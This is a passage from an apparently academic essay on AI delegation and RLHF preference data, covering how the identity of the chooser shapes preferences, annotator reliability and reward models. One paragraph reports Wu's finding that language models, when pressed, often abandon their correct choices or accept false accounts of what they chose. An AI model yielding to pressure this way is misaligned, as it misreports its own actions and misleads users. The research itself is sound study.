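| Workers competing for the job (Dargnies and colleagues) | Hire one of them | Human |
| The public (Kaiser and colleagues) | Decide in risky situations | Human |
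| Consumers (Nyilasy and colleagues) | Uphold existing moral rules | AI |

The studies differ in too many ways to prove that the respondent's role explains the pattern. The two on hiring come closest to a fair test. Stakes alone explain less of the pattern. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), by Sim, Quek and colleagues, cites work by Candrian and Scherer in which people facing a possible loss were more willing to delegate to an AI because they saw it as free of self-interest. But when Hüholt and Szech had students choose which of two donations to destroy, rather than which to make, the share who delegated to the AI hardly changed (16% against 18%).

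Someone who uses an assistant to choose her seat at a dinner belongs in two rows of the table. She would otherwise have to choose the seat herself, so she may be glad to hand over the choice, but she will also sit there. None of these experiments shows which role would matter more.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys can cover decisions that researchers could not stage in an experiment. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one task from every area, so each task received about 58 answers. People were more willing to automate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. In their written answers, many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they made the final decision.

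People seem relatively willing to let an AI do low-stakes shopping for them. Majerová, Nadányiová and Pátík (2026) surveyed 420 young Czech consumers for *Delegating Consumer Choice to AI* and found that most viewed delegated choices positively, especially for physical products. In a survey in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents wanted an AI to ask before acting on matters such as money, medicine or family logistics, even if that made it slower.

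When an AI asks first, the user still makes the choice, at least formally. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, examined what changes when the AI makes the choice instead. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and built three advisors for each person. The first recommended the decision that the person's values favored, but for reasons the person cared less about. The second recommended the opposite decision, for reasons the person cared about. The third recommended the favored decision for reasons the person cared about.

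Participants read the advisors' answers to eight everyday dilemmas and picked the advisor they would rather ask. They most often chose the one that shared their reasons but made the opposite recommendation, about 40% of the time. Perhaps people want an advisor to tell them something they haven't already thought of. When they considered using the same advisors for new tasks, the balance shifted by 13 percentage points towards the advisor that matched both their reasons and their recommendation. The share who wanted none of the advisors was 12% when the advisor would only be consulted and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

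Something similar happens in preference learning, where annotators judge text but the system trained on their answers may act. Park and colleagues found that the advisor people most like to read is not reliably the one they would choose for a task, and that more than a third would rather have no AI act at all. A comparison between two AI answers cannot record that last preference, because both options come from an AI.

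However, the tasks were hypothetical, and the donation experiment showed that people may become more willing to delegate to an AI when a decision is real. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) notes that stated preferences usually concern a whole task and may not match what people do from moment to moment while working with an AI. Schaap and Bosse cite research in which people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether they used that advice.

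Context can also change what sort of help people say they want. A blog post, *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, describes a study by Wiesenfeld and Nov on health and finance. People wanted a human expert to list the options and recommend one, but wanted an AI only to list them. In the negotiation game, however, people most liked the AI that recommended moves. The difference may come from the task, since a bad trade of chips does little harm.

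Some decisions must go to a delegate because the person can no longer make them. In advance care planning, people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. Sim and colleagues ran four workshops in which 15 people aged 40 or over trained an AI to act for them. The AI then decided whether they should be resuscitated in five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants agreed with its decisions 86.7% of the time.

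Sim and colleagues cite earlier research in which human proxies misstated patients' wishes about a third of the time. Comparing the AI with those proxies favors the AI, because participants judged it just after training it, while a family member may have to rely on a conversation from years before. But six of the 15 participants could not name a person they trusted to act as their proxy. For them, the alternative to an AI might be a stranger, and surveys about keeping humans in charge seldom include that comparison.

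Some participants wanted the AI to help them think through their wishes while they still could, and others wanted it to defend those wishes if relatives disagreed. Others would let it decide, provided that a human signed off. Someone who will lose the ability to decide can't keep the choice for herself, so if she values choosing, she can only exercise it by picking and instructing a proxy while she is well.

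### Distrust of the machine and the wish to choose

Someone who keeps a decision instead of delegating it to an AI may think the AI would decide badly, or she may simply want to make the decision herself. These reasons look the same in a record of who decided, but evidence that the AI decides well should persuade only someone with the first reason to delegate.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf draw on this difference. Their participants knew that the delegates performed better and still kept too many decisions, so the researchers attribute much of what others call distrust of algorithms to a general wish for autonomy. Distrust of machines can't explain why people were even less willing to delegate to a human. In another experiment, reported in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, they varied the financial reward for ceding control to an algorithm, with and without information about its accuracy.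 In some cases the information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm, which suggests that doubts about competence also play a part.

People may also misjudge their own ability. The University of Cologne's *Collaboration and delegation between humans and artificial intelligence* describes an image classification experiment in which participants delegated the wrong images to an AI even when they tried to delegate well, because they could not tell which ones they would get wrong. Someone like this trusts the AI and doesn't mind delegating, but keeps decisions she should give up, which an observer could easily mistake for a love of choosing. In the negotiation game, though, overconfidence was probably not the main reason for refusing help, because the players who wanted no AI had been the least confident about playing well.

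The survey by Wheeler and colleagues is some evidence that trust and the value of doing something oneself are separate. When they analysed several factors together, people who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, and people who feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less. Worries about privacy had no independent relation to how much automation people wanted. These are correlations among people who had already used AI. Fulfilment also covers more than choosing, since a keen cook may be happy to let software pick the recipe if she does the cooking.

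The AI may also not know what the person wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people each make 13 choices between two lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One AI received the choices and another received the instructions. On 13 new pairs, the AI with the choices matched 74% of the person's picks, and the one with the instructions matched 71%. As few as two choices were as informative as the written instructions.

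In this experiment, pairwise comparisons conveyed people's tastes better than their own instructions did. The problem was more with how people wrote their instructions than with the format, since instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices. But about a quarter of participants were better served by their own instructions, and people could not tell which method suited them better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, participants did no better than chance at picking the one that matched them more closely. So a choice between delegates may reflect a mistaken belief about which will do better, even when money is at stake.

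The match rate also doesn't measure whether a person would rather pick the lotteries herself. An AI gets a perfect score if it picks every lottery she would have picked, whether or not she wanted to delegate. Participants had to choose between the two AIs and could not keep the decision for themselves.

The matched lotteries of Freundt and colleagues could fill this gap, because a delegate's skill and knowledge hardly matter when both options are equally good. If the delegate were an AI instead of a stranger, someone who merely doubted its competence should pay almost nothing to keep the choice. Someone who paid as much to keep the choice from an AI as from a stranger would probably want to choose for herself or dislike any delegate, and someone who paid more to keep it from the AI would have a particular objection to machines. None of these experiments with AI delegates matched the options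 in this way, so their estimates of how much people want to choose still partly reflect doubt about who would choose better.

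## What tests of comparison data show about how answers are made

In the delegation experiments, researchers knew what each participant was deciding and what it would cost. Developers see only which of two answers an annotator preferred when labeling their training data, and they have to guess what question the annotator was trying to answer.

### Whose judgment an annotator gives

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator might have. Under the extension model, annotators answer as the designers would, so a designer who disagrees with an answer can overrule it. Under the evidence model, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact (whether a dose is safe) or about what a community thinks (whether a joke is offensive), so a designer who disagrees has some reason to reconsider. Under the authority model, annotators decide, as a jury does. The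 designers have reason to comply even if they think the decision is wrong, because the annotators are a random or representative sample of the public.

An annotator can choose differently between the same two replies without contradicting themselves, because the question they are answering depends on their role. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a place at a conference dinner. In one reply, the assistant says it took the seat next to the guest of honour the moment booking opened. In the other, it says it booked a seat in the middle of the room and left the best one for somebody else. An annotator standing in for the designers may recall that their guidelines reward getting the user the best result, and choose the first reply. If asked to report what people think, the same annotator may say that most diners would find the first reply pushy, and choose the second. If given authority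 to decide how assistants should behave, the annotator may consider what would happen if every diner's assistant rushed to book the same seat, and again choose the second.

If annotators divide evenly among the three jobs and all reason this way, the grander seat wins a third of the comparisons and its score ends up 0.69 points below the other's. That looks like a mild preference for modest seats, though none of the annotators may have one. Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that they were doing the same job, because there are only two replies to choose from, so at least two of the three jobs must lead to the same answer.

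The wording of instructions can suggest which job annotators are meant to do. Coyne's examples include asking which output best fits company policy, whether most people would find an output offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it at all. Actual instructions are often vaguer. OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they favored annotator applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. But they told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without specifying by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators agree so little, and calls for experiments to test this.

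*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides some evidence that people answer differently depending on what their answers will be used for. In five studies, people responded to offers in the ultimatum game, and the researchers told some of them that their decisions would train an AI. According to WashU, the researchers' university, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums were between $1 and $6. People who thought they were training an AI insisted on a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained an AI.

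These participants behaved a little like Coyne's legislators, although nobody had asked them to take that role. They may have cared about what the AI would learn as well as about the money. If so, rejecting an unfair offer when an AI is learning from the choice is a different comprehensive outcome from rejecting it when none is. A developer who trained on their answers would overestimate how much money people give up for fairness when no AI is learning from them.

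Coyne's three models describe the annotator's role in relation to the designers, not who reserves the seat. An annotator with full authority could still be imagining the user, a friend or an AI making the booking. Instructions that define only the annotator's role therefore don't specify who the annotator should imagine making the choice.

### Choices that annotators did not make

Annotators may not be firmly committed to their answers, whatever they think their task is. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online for an ordinary annotation task in which they read a conversation, compared two AI replies and selected the better one. Participants then explained their choice on a new page that displayed the selected reply. On four trials per person (200 in all), the page instead displayed the rejected reply, under a heading saying the participant had selected it.

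Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 detected none. Some defended the reply they had rejected, citing details found only in that reply. One had picked an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rival reply, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Others did not notice that the text had changed but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it.

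People who don't notice a swap might still make the same choice if asked again. Wu did not ask them to repeat the original comparison, and in a real project nobody swaps the replies, so the recorded answer is the one the annotator gave. The page also showed only one reply, with no label to check against. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting annotators' explanations than against trusting their choices. If a developer asked annotators afterwards which chooser they had pictured, they could presumably describe one they hadn't pictured, just as they can explain choices they didn't make.

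Wu also flipped labels in a public dataset of comparisons and trained two reward models on the result. This test bears directly on hidden choosers. The woman with the last mango prefers it by 1 point if someone else chooses, but prefers the apple by 1 point if she chooses. An answer she gives while picturing herself as the chooser is therefore statistically identical to a flipped answer about someone else's choice. If she pictures herself as the chooser in 30% of the comparisons, the developer's data is equivalent to data with 30% of the labels flipped.

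Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% flipped, the smaller model was still right more than 61% of the time. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it can stay nearly level while the gap shrinks.

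Wu also found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact, while flipping those on the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Hidden choosers would tend to cause the more damaging flips, because a change of chooser reverses preferences most easily where the gap is narrow.

Replacing human annotators with language models does not clearly help. Wu told fifteen models, in a calm follow-up message, that they had chosen the reply they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted this. But when Wu named the choice correctly and pressed the models to abandon it, the typical model gave way 91% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account in 1.5% of trials when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation, and in 52% when its first message had contained only a letter. (Newer models have overtaken most of the fifteen,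 so the rates may be out of date.)

### Unstable answers and answers that depend on the chooser

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compared people's answers with the same people's earlier answers. They sorted answers into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to respond. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as an annotator misreading it. The rest are genuine preferences, which should stay the same after a delay or a change of wording.

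The data are ratings from 0 to 100, because the more common datasets rarely ask one person about the same output twice. In a dataset called PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. There were 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them.

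In 44 of these inconsistent pairs, the two items were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions cover only answers already selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most annotations are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the content. Widely varying ratings of a greeting, for example, count as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an attitude about. The finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude therefore tells us little.

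In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. More consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This suggests that inconsistency doesn't simply average out. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could be mechanical, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

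People whose preferences depend on who chooses can fail these tests even when their answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues treat different answers to equivalent questions as a warning sign, which is sensible when only the wording differs. But "the good seat, which I took" and "the good seat, which my host gave me" share most of their words and still differ to a guest who cares who chose. The researchers used an automatic similarity measure to find candidate pairs in PluriHarms, then read them to decide which were equivalent. A developer who skipped the reading might class the guest as unreliable and discard her answers, so that the dataset kept only people who don't mind who chooses.

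Identifying the chooser and asking her the same question again distinguishes the two cases. The table shows how often her two answers would differ if she follows the Bradley-Terry model.

| Person | Same chooser both times | A different chooser each time |
|---|---|---|
| Has no preference between mango and apple | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers the mango by 1 point, whoever chooses | 39% | 39% |
| Prefers the mango by 1 point, or the apple by 1 point if she chooses | 39% | 61% |

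Only the woman in the last row disagrees with herself more often when the chooser changes. With one chooser, her answers are no steadier than those of the person in the row above, so a consistency test would find nothing unusual. Showing that her preference depends on who chooses requires both columns, and measuring the gap between them requires many repetitions. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms contains the data for the second column.

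### Judging results and judging decisions

A perfectly stable answer may still concern something other than the result. Before RLHF became the standard way to train language models, researchers used it to teach simulated robots and game players, with annotators comparing two short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption was that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge how good the decisions were instead. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play. In a game without chance,

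$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big(\text{reward during the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the most reward a player could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move and earns 50 for reaching its destination. In one clip it drives three squares towards the destination, and in the other, three squares away. The van loses 3 points in each clip, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will split evenly between them. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 6 because the van has wasted three moves and needs three more to get back. A model based on regret therefore predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the first clip.

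Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned a game of this kind. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the total-reward model, with an average penalty of 0.57 compared with 0.62. A coin toss would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave the answer people chose a probability of about 57%, and the total-reward model gave it about 54%. The improvement is modest, but the researchers had designed the game so that the best move was often hard to see.

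They also proved that what can be identified from people's answers depends on whether they judge results or decisions. Imagine a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and otherwise wins a prize. Someone who judges results, and answers without error, always ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. Those answers are the same whether the prize is 9 points or 11, so they can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges decisions prefers any clip of the gamble to the safe option if the prize is 11, even a clip in which the player loses, and prefers the safe option if the prize is 9. Her answers show whether the gamble is worth taking, but not that winning is better than losing.

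The experiment with people does not fully distinguish annotators who judged the driving from those who simply looked ahead to the van's prospects, because the game involved no chance. Without chance, a good decision always leaves the van in a good position, so both kinds of annotator would give the same answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addressed the practical consequence that many projects collect preferences from real people and then interpret them as totals of reward.

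Later work tried to change what annotators judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, gave people the same kind of driving game and varied the question. Some saw "Which path do you prefer?", others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards total reward (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Each group had nine people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities worked better. In groups of ten, answers shifted clearly towards whichever quantity people had been trained to calculate.

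When the researchers added chance to the game, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved people towards judging decisions, although the question was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. So wording can change what annotators evaluate, but not always as the form's designer intends. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the competing models mostly coincide when people compare single replies from a language model, which is the usual task. The difference between the models should matter more as annotators begin to judge AI work on tasks with many steps.

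Regret brings the comparison closer to a process preference, because it depends on how well someone chose as well as on the outcome. But it doesn't depend on who chose. If two people drove the van along the same route, the formula would give both clips the same regret, just as it would if the guest and her host had each picked the same chair. The driving games do show that annotators respond to more than the rewards in a clip, and that a learner can recover some of what else they respond to if its model has a term for it.

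### Past choices as instructions to an AI

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, an AI given a person's past choices matched 74% of her later picks, and an AI given her written instructions matched 71%. An AI with no information about her matched 65%, so the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. Much of the agreement came from lotteries on which most people agree. When one lottery was plainly better, the AI given past choices was right 99% of the time, compared with about 70% on the other questions.

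Ellis and Huang also fitted a simple utility curve with logistic errors to each person's 13 choices, much as Freundt and colleagues had done. The curves matched 75% of later choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from the AI's 74%. A conventional model of pairwise comparisons therefore predicted choices between lotteries about as well as a leading language model of the time.

Both AIs did worse for people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. Someone might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but choose the larger prize when the chances fall to 25% for the smaller prize and 20% for the larger. Each such pattern lowered the match rate by 2.6 percentage points for the AI given the choices and by 4.1 for the AI given the instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that complicated preferences are harder to put into words than to act on. A preference that depends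 on who chooses may well be complicated in this way. But the participant was the chooser in all 13 comparisons, so the record of choices could not have shown such a preference.

The match rate also does not measure whether a person wanted an AI to pick for her, although three of the four sets of picks that could determine her bonus came from an AI. This is especially unfair to written instructions, because a person can write "ask me first if I could end up with nothing", which no list of lottery choices can express. That instruction would have been wasted in this experiment, because the AI had to pick and asking earned no credit. The small advantage of choices over instructions therefore holds for what people want from a lottery and may not extend to how they want someone to choose it. AIs may also differ in how much weight they give written instructions. When a person's choices and instructions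 favored different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 with access to both followed the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

### Reward models that read the context

Even if comparisons recorded who was choosing, a reward model would still have to use that information. Pitis and colleagues tested whether reward models use other kinds of context. They start from Sen's distinction between basic value judgments, which are meant to hold in all circumstances, and non-basic ones, which further information could overturn. They argue that most annotations are non-basic.

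One dataset has more than 20,000 comparisons. Each prompt comes with two replies and two contexts, and the better reply under one context is the worse reply under the other. For example, an essay defending pineapple on pizza should cover nutritional and historical facts under one context and the economic impact under the other. A model that ignores the context can only be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after training on data of this kind.

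| Context the model received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% |
| A sentence stating what matters | 87% | 99% |
| A description of the situation | 75% | 96% |
| A profile of the user | 71% | 80% |

The model's accuracy falls as the context becomes less direct, from a sentence stating what matters to a description of a situation. A statement about who is choosing would probably be more like the description. "Your host is choosing" does not explain why the guest now wants the comfortable chair, so the model has to account for the fact that people feel differently about taking something and being given it.

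Models also ignored context that conflicted with what they had learned. Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons and added an instruction to prefer bad replies, so a model that followed it would have disagreed with most of the original human preferences. The 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with 65% of them, and with 52% after the special training. A reward model that has learned to score comfortable chairs highly might likewise ignore a note about the chooser.

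More encouragingly, a user's comparisons may reveal context that nobody writes down. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer a user's profile from 32 of that user's comparisons. With the inferred profile, the trained model predicted 76% of the user's other preferences, compared with 80% when it had the true profile and 53% when it had none. But the users were fictional, and GPT-4 Turbo had supplied their preferences. People checked 100 comparisons from each of the two main versions of the dataset and agreed with at least 95% of the labels. This shows that the labels are sensible, but it doesn't show that real users' profiles are as easy to infer.

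In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) separate what a person wants from how much each feature matters in a given context. For example, a robot's user may always value safety over speed, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. With simulated users, their method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives. It would suit the mango example, since the woman always dislikes embarrassment, but this matters only when she takes the fruit herself.

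*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that a model can adapt to people with unfamiliar preferences if it is given both their answers to comparisons and the time each person took to answer, but not if it is given the answers alone. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests personalized reward models by reversing a user's earlier preferences and counting how often the model's prediction also reverses. *PairPref* (2026) keeps a user's preference and request the same and changes the situation, so that an assistant should follow the preference in one case but not in the other.

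None of these tests varies who chooses. A search of one preprint server for benchmarks of context-conditioned reward models, covering June 2025 onwards, found none that does either. The search was narrow, and a suitable dataset may exist under another description or in another field.

The format Pitis and colleagues used would be easy to adapt. The two replies could report the good seat and the plain one, and one context could state that the host chose, the other that the guest did. A reward model that passed this test would have learned the reversal, but it could still be wrong about whether the guest wants to choose, which only comparisons across choosers could test.

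## What follows when an AI acts on someone's behalf

Suppose a woman travelling to a conference leaves the arrangements to an AI assistant. Its developer trained it on her comparisons of end results, such as which seat she would rather sit in and which book she would rather see her brother unwrap. The scores it learned from these comparisons are exactly right for results that somebody else brings about, but none of the questions mentioned who would do the choosing. The assistant can use her accounts and spend her money, and in one afternoon it makes three errors.

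### Three errors

Suppose an assistant is booking the woman's seat at a conference dinner, and one place is left beside the guest of honour. She would be delighted if the organisers put her there, so that seat scores 1 point more than the one near the kitchen, and at $\beta=5$ the assistant books it more than 99% of the time. But when she chooses her own seat, the one beside the guest of honour is worth 1 point less to her than the one near the kitchen. Because her preference is a reversal, the assistant almost always books a seat that she would accept from the organisers but would not choose for herself.

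Her brother's birthday falls in the same week. Two books would please him equally, and the assistant orders one of them. She had been looking forward to picking his present and would have given something up to do it, so choosing had a positive intrinsic value for her. That value raises both books by the same amount when she picks, so it never showed in her comparisons. It won't show in her feedback either if the assistant asks only whether she likes the book, since she does like it.

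She also has a spare ticket for the opening concert, and two colleagues have asked for it. Their scores are equal, and this time the assistant hands the decision back to her. Now she has to disappoint one of them, and both will know that she chose. She would have paid to avoid this choice, so her intrinsic value of choosing is negative here.

A learner given only scores can't distinguish the books from the ticket, because both are ties. An assistant that settles ties by itself gets the ticket right and the book wrong, and one that asks about ties does the reverse. Always asking is the better blanket rule if people feel about an AI as participants in the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues felt about the stranger, though it still fails everyone who would rather not choose. If people feel about an AI as the participants felt about the coin, the advantage of always asking is half as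 large.

### Whether the assistant's taking is her own

The dinner booking was an error only if the woman regards it as something she did, and there is a good case that she should. The seat is in her name, and the assistant had no claim to a seat of its own. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) similarly defines a right to let software operate one's online accounts. Under that definition, the user can withdraw permission at any time, and the software can do only what she could have done by hand, acting as her representative rather than as a new account holder. On this view, someone who gets the good seat through an assistant has taken it as surely as someone who fills in the web form. The paper is about whether platforms may block such software, not about embarrassment, but the diners who see her name card beside the guest of honour will probably also think that she took the seat.

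On the other side, she did not pick this seat and may not have known that it was free. People who delegate a decision also tend to feel less responsible for it, as Hüholt and Szech's participants did. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) starts from human relationships, where what is appropriate depends on which partner acts. For example, a boss may give an employee orders, but not the reverse. The garden party fits this pattern, since the host may steer the guest to the best chair but the guest may not choose it for herself. If getting good seats is part of an assistant's job, then neither the assistant nor the guest grabbed the chair.

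Both answers can be right about the same booking, because being answerable for an act is different from feeling that one has done it. The assistant should go by how the woman sees the booking, and it can act sensibly without being sure of her view. Let $q$ be the probability that she would regard the booking as hers. The good seat is then worth $1-2q$ points more than the plain one on average, so the assistant should take it only if $q$ is below one half. An assistant that relies on her comparisons of end results effectively treats $q$ as zero.

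### One dose and two children

Giving away a concert ticket is a mild version of a case Sen describes. Dr Chang has one dose of medicine and two sick children who need it. She would rather draw lots than decide which child gets it.

Scores for end results cannot represent Dr Chang's strict preference for drawing lots over naming a child. If treating the older child is worth $a$ and treating the younger is worth $b$, drawing lots is worth $(a+b)/2$ on average, which is never more than the larger of the two. A learner that uses such scores can therefore, at best, rate drawing lots as equal to naming a child.

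A developer could list "draw lots" as a third option, and her comparisons would then show that she prefers it to naming either child. But the assistant has to act after the draw. Suppose the lot falls on the younger child. If the assistant now scores its options from scratch, drawing lots still scores higher than naming a child, so it draws again. If it can draw only once, and the dose is slightly more likely to work for the older child, it gives the dose to the older child and ignores the lot. To follow the draw, it has to treat "the younger child, because the lot fell that way" as a different outcome from "the younger child, because I chose that child".

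An AI that samples its answers chooses partly by chance, as a lottery does, but its odds can be uneven. With a gap of 0.1 points and $\beta=5$, it would give the dose to the older child 62% of the time. The parents also could not watch the draw. If many hospitals used the same assistant, it would favor the same kind of child in all of them. Flanigan and Si showed that questions about single cases can miss what people think of a whole rule.

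Because Dr Chang acts for others, an assistant should also go along with her only up to a point. Suppose either child would die without the dose, which would save the older child 90% of the time and the younger 50%. Drawing lots would then save 0.7 lives on average, while giving the dose to the older child would save 0.9. She might still prefer to draw lots, either because she thinks both children deserve a chance or because she can't bear to choose, and her comparisons would look the same in both cases. The parents could share the first reason. The second is a reason to let somebody else choose, but hardly a reason to save fewer children.

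### When recommendations match but preferences differ

Checking the assistant's recommendations against what the person would pick may not catch such errors. Kops and Tsakas (2026) show in *Choice via AI* that the two can have different preferences even when every recommendation matches the person's choice. In their model, an AI may misread a menu. They require only that if one menu contains everything on another, the AI sees in the larger menu everything it sees in the smaller one. The AI then recommends the best option it sees, according to its own ranking.

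Suppose a person ranks mangoes above apples and apples above bananas, and the AI never notices bananas. Whenever she has more than one of these fruits to choose from, it recommends the one she would pick. But the AI could rank bananas anywhere, and its recommendations wouldn't show where. If an update taught it to notice bananas, it might start recommending them over mangoes.

In this example, a menu with a single option would expose the problem. If the only option is a banana, the AI has to recommend something it does see, such as an apple, even though the menu has no apple. Kops and Tsakas prove that both the ranking and the misreadings can be recovered under a stronger condition, which is that the AI sees one menu as part of another only when it really is. An AI that gives the same answer to a lone apple and a lone banana fails this condition.

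The trouble in their model comes from misread menus, not from who chooses. But the conference assistant has a similar blind spot, since it agrees with the woman whenever someone else chooses. A polite assistant would also fail their test of whether recommendations could come from a single ranking. Suppose it recommends a mango when that is the only fruit, switches to an apple when one is added, and switches back when a second mango is added. In their model, the first switch reveals that it ranks apples above mangoes, and the second reveals the opposite.

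Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks directly whose preferences an AI agent implements. In this model the AI follows the person's utility $u$ with probability $\alpha$, which Suleymanov calls compliance, and otherwise follows a utility $v$ of its own:

$$P_{AI}(x\mid S)=\alpha\,P_u(x\mid S)+(1-\alpha)\,P_v(x\mid S).$$

Here $P_u$ picks each option on the menu $S$ with probability proportional to its utility $u$, and $P_v$ does the same with $v$. Each part satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but a mixture of two different utilities does not, and $\alpha$ can be inferred from the size of the violation. In one example, a person picks three options with probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth, while the AI picks each a third of the time. When only the first two are on offer, the AI picks the second 53% of the time, although it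 picked them equally often from the full menu. Together with the person's choices, this shift implies that $\alpha$ is one half and that the AI's own ranking is the reverse of the person's.

Analysts who see only the AI's choices can usually recover both utilities if there are at least four options, but they can't tell which is the user's. An AI that follows its user 75% of the time looks the same as one that follows her 25% of the time.

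The model uses the person's own choices as the standard, which goes wrong if her preferences depend on the chooser. When the woman with the last mango picks for herself, her utilities for the mango and the apple are in the ratio $e^{-1}$ to 1. If an AI is like a host to her and serves her perfectly by choosing as she would want a host to choose, its utilities are in the ratio $e$ to 1. The two sets of utilities are exact inverses, which is Suleymanov's definition of an adversarial AI. The model needs a third option, which could make the inversion inexact, but the model would still put this AI's compliance at zero.

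Menu dependence causes a different confusion. An assistant that copied her manners would violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and an analyst who took every violation as a sign of the AI's own preferences would be wrong. The analyst could discover the mistake by checking how well a mixture of fixed utilities fits the choices. Adding a second mango raises the chance that she takes the first one from 27% to 42%, and no such mixture can produce that increase.

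### What each remedy would reveal

The table gives the errors that each of four remedies would prevent if it worked as intended.

| Remedy | The good seat | The brother's present | The spare ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across choosers, including an AI | Prevents the error | Prevents the error | Prevents the error |
| A priced option to delegate | Misses it | Prevents the error | Prevents the error |
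| Asking before acting | Leaves her in the plain seat | Prevents the error | Causes the error |
| Learning her priorities | Probably prevents it | May prevent it | May prevent it |

Comparisons across choosers reveal the most and require few new kinds of question. With ten options and four choosers, nine comparisons per chooser (36 in all) link the options, and three more link the choosers. The larger problem is the number of answers needed. If someone gains 3 points from choosing, there is a 78% chance that she will say five times in a row that she would rather pick an apple than receive one, compared with 3% for someone who doesn't care who chooses. But someone who gains 0.3 points would say so in 57% of comparisons, and telling her apart from someone who doesn't care would take about 350 answers (for a 5% significance test with 80% power), more than any user will give. Developers could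 therefore learn strong tastes for individuals, but could learn weak ones only as averages over many people. The answers would also be hypothetical, and the donation experiment showed how far such answers can mislead a learner.

A price works better with one person because it measures how strongly she prefers an option as well as which one she prefers. Freundt and colleagues needed ten questions about price. A deployed assistant would not have to charge money, because choosing already takes time. When two hotels have nearly equal scores for a user, it could offer to book one at once or show her both, and record how often she spends two minutes looking. If she trusts the scores, she has little reason to look unless she likes to choose. However, using closely matched options hides reversals, such as when a user would love to be given the good seat but may refuse to send an assistant for it.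 The offer can also put her in the position of Norma, who refused to hand over a decision she wished she had never had.

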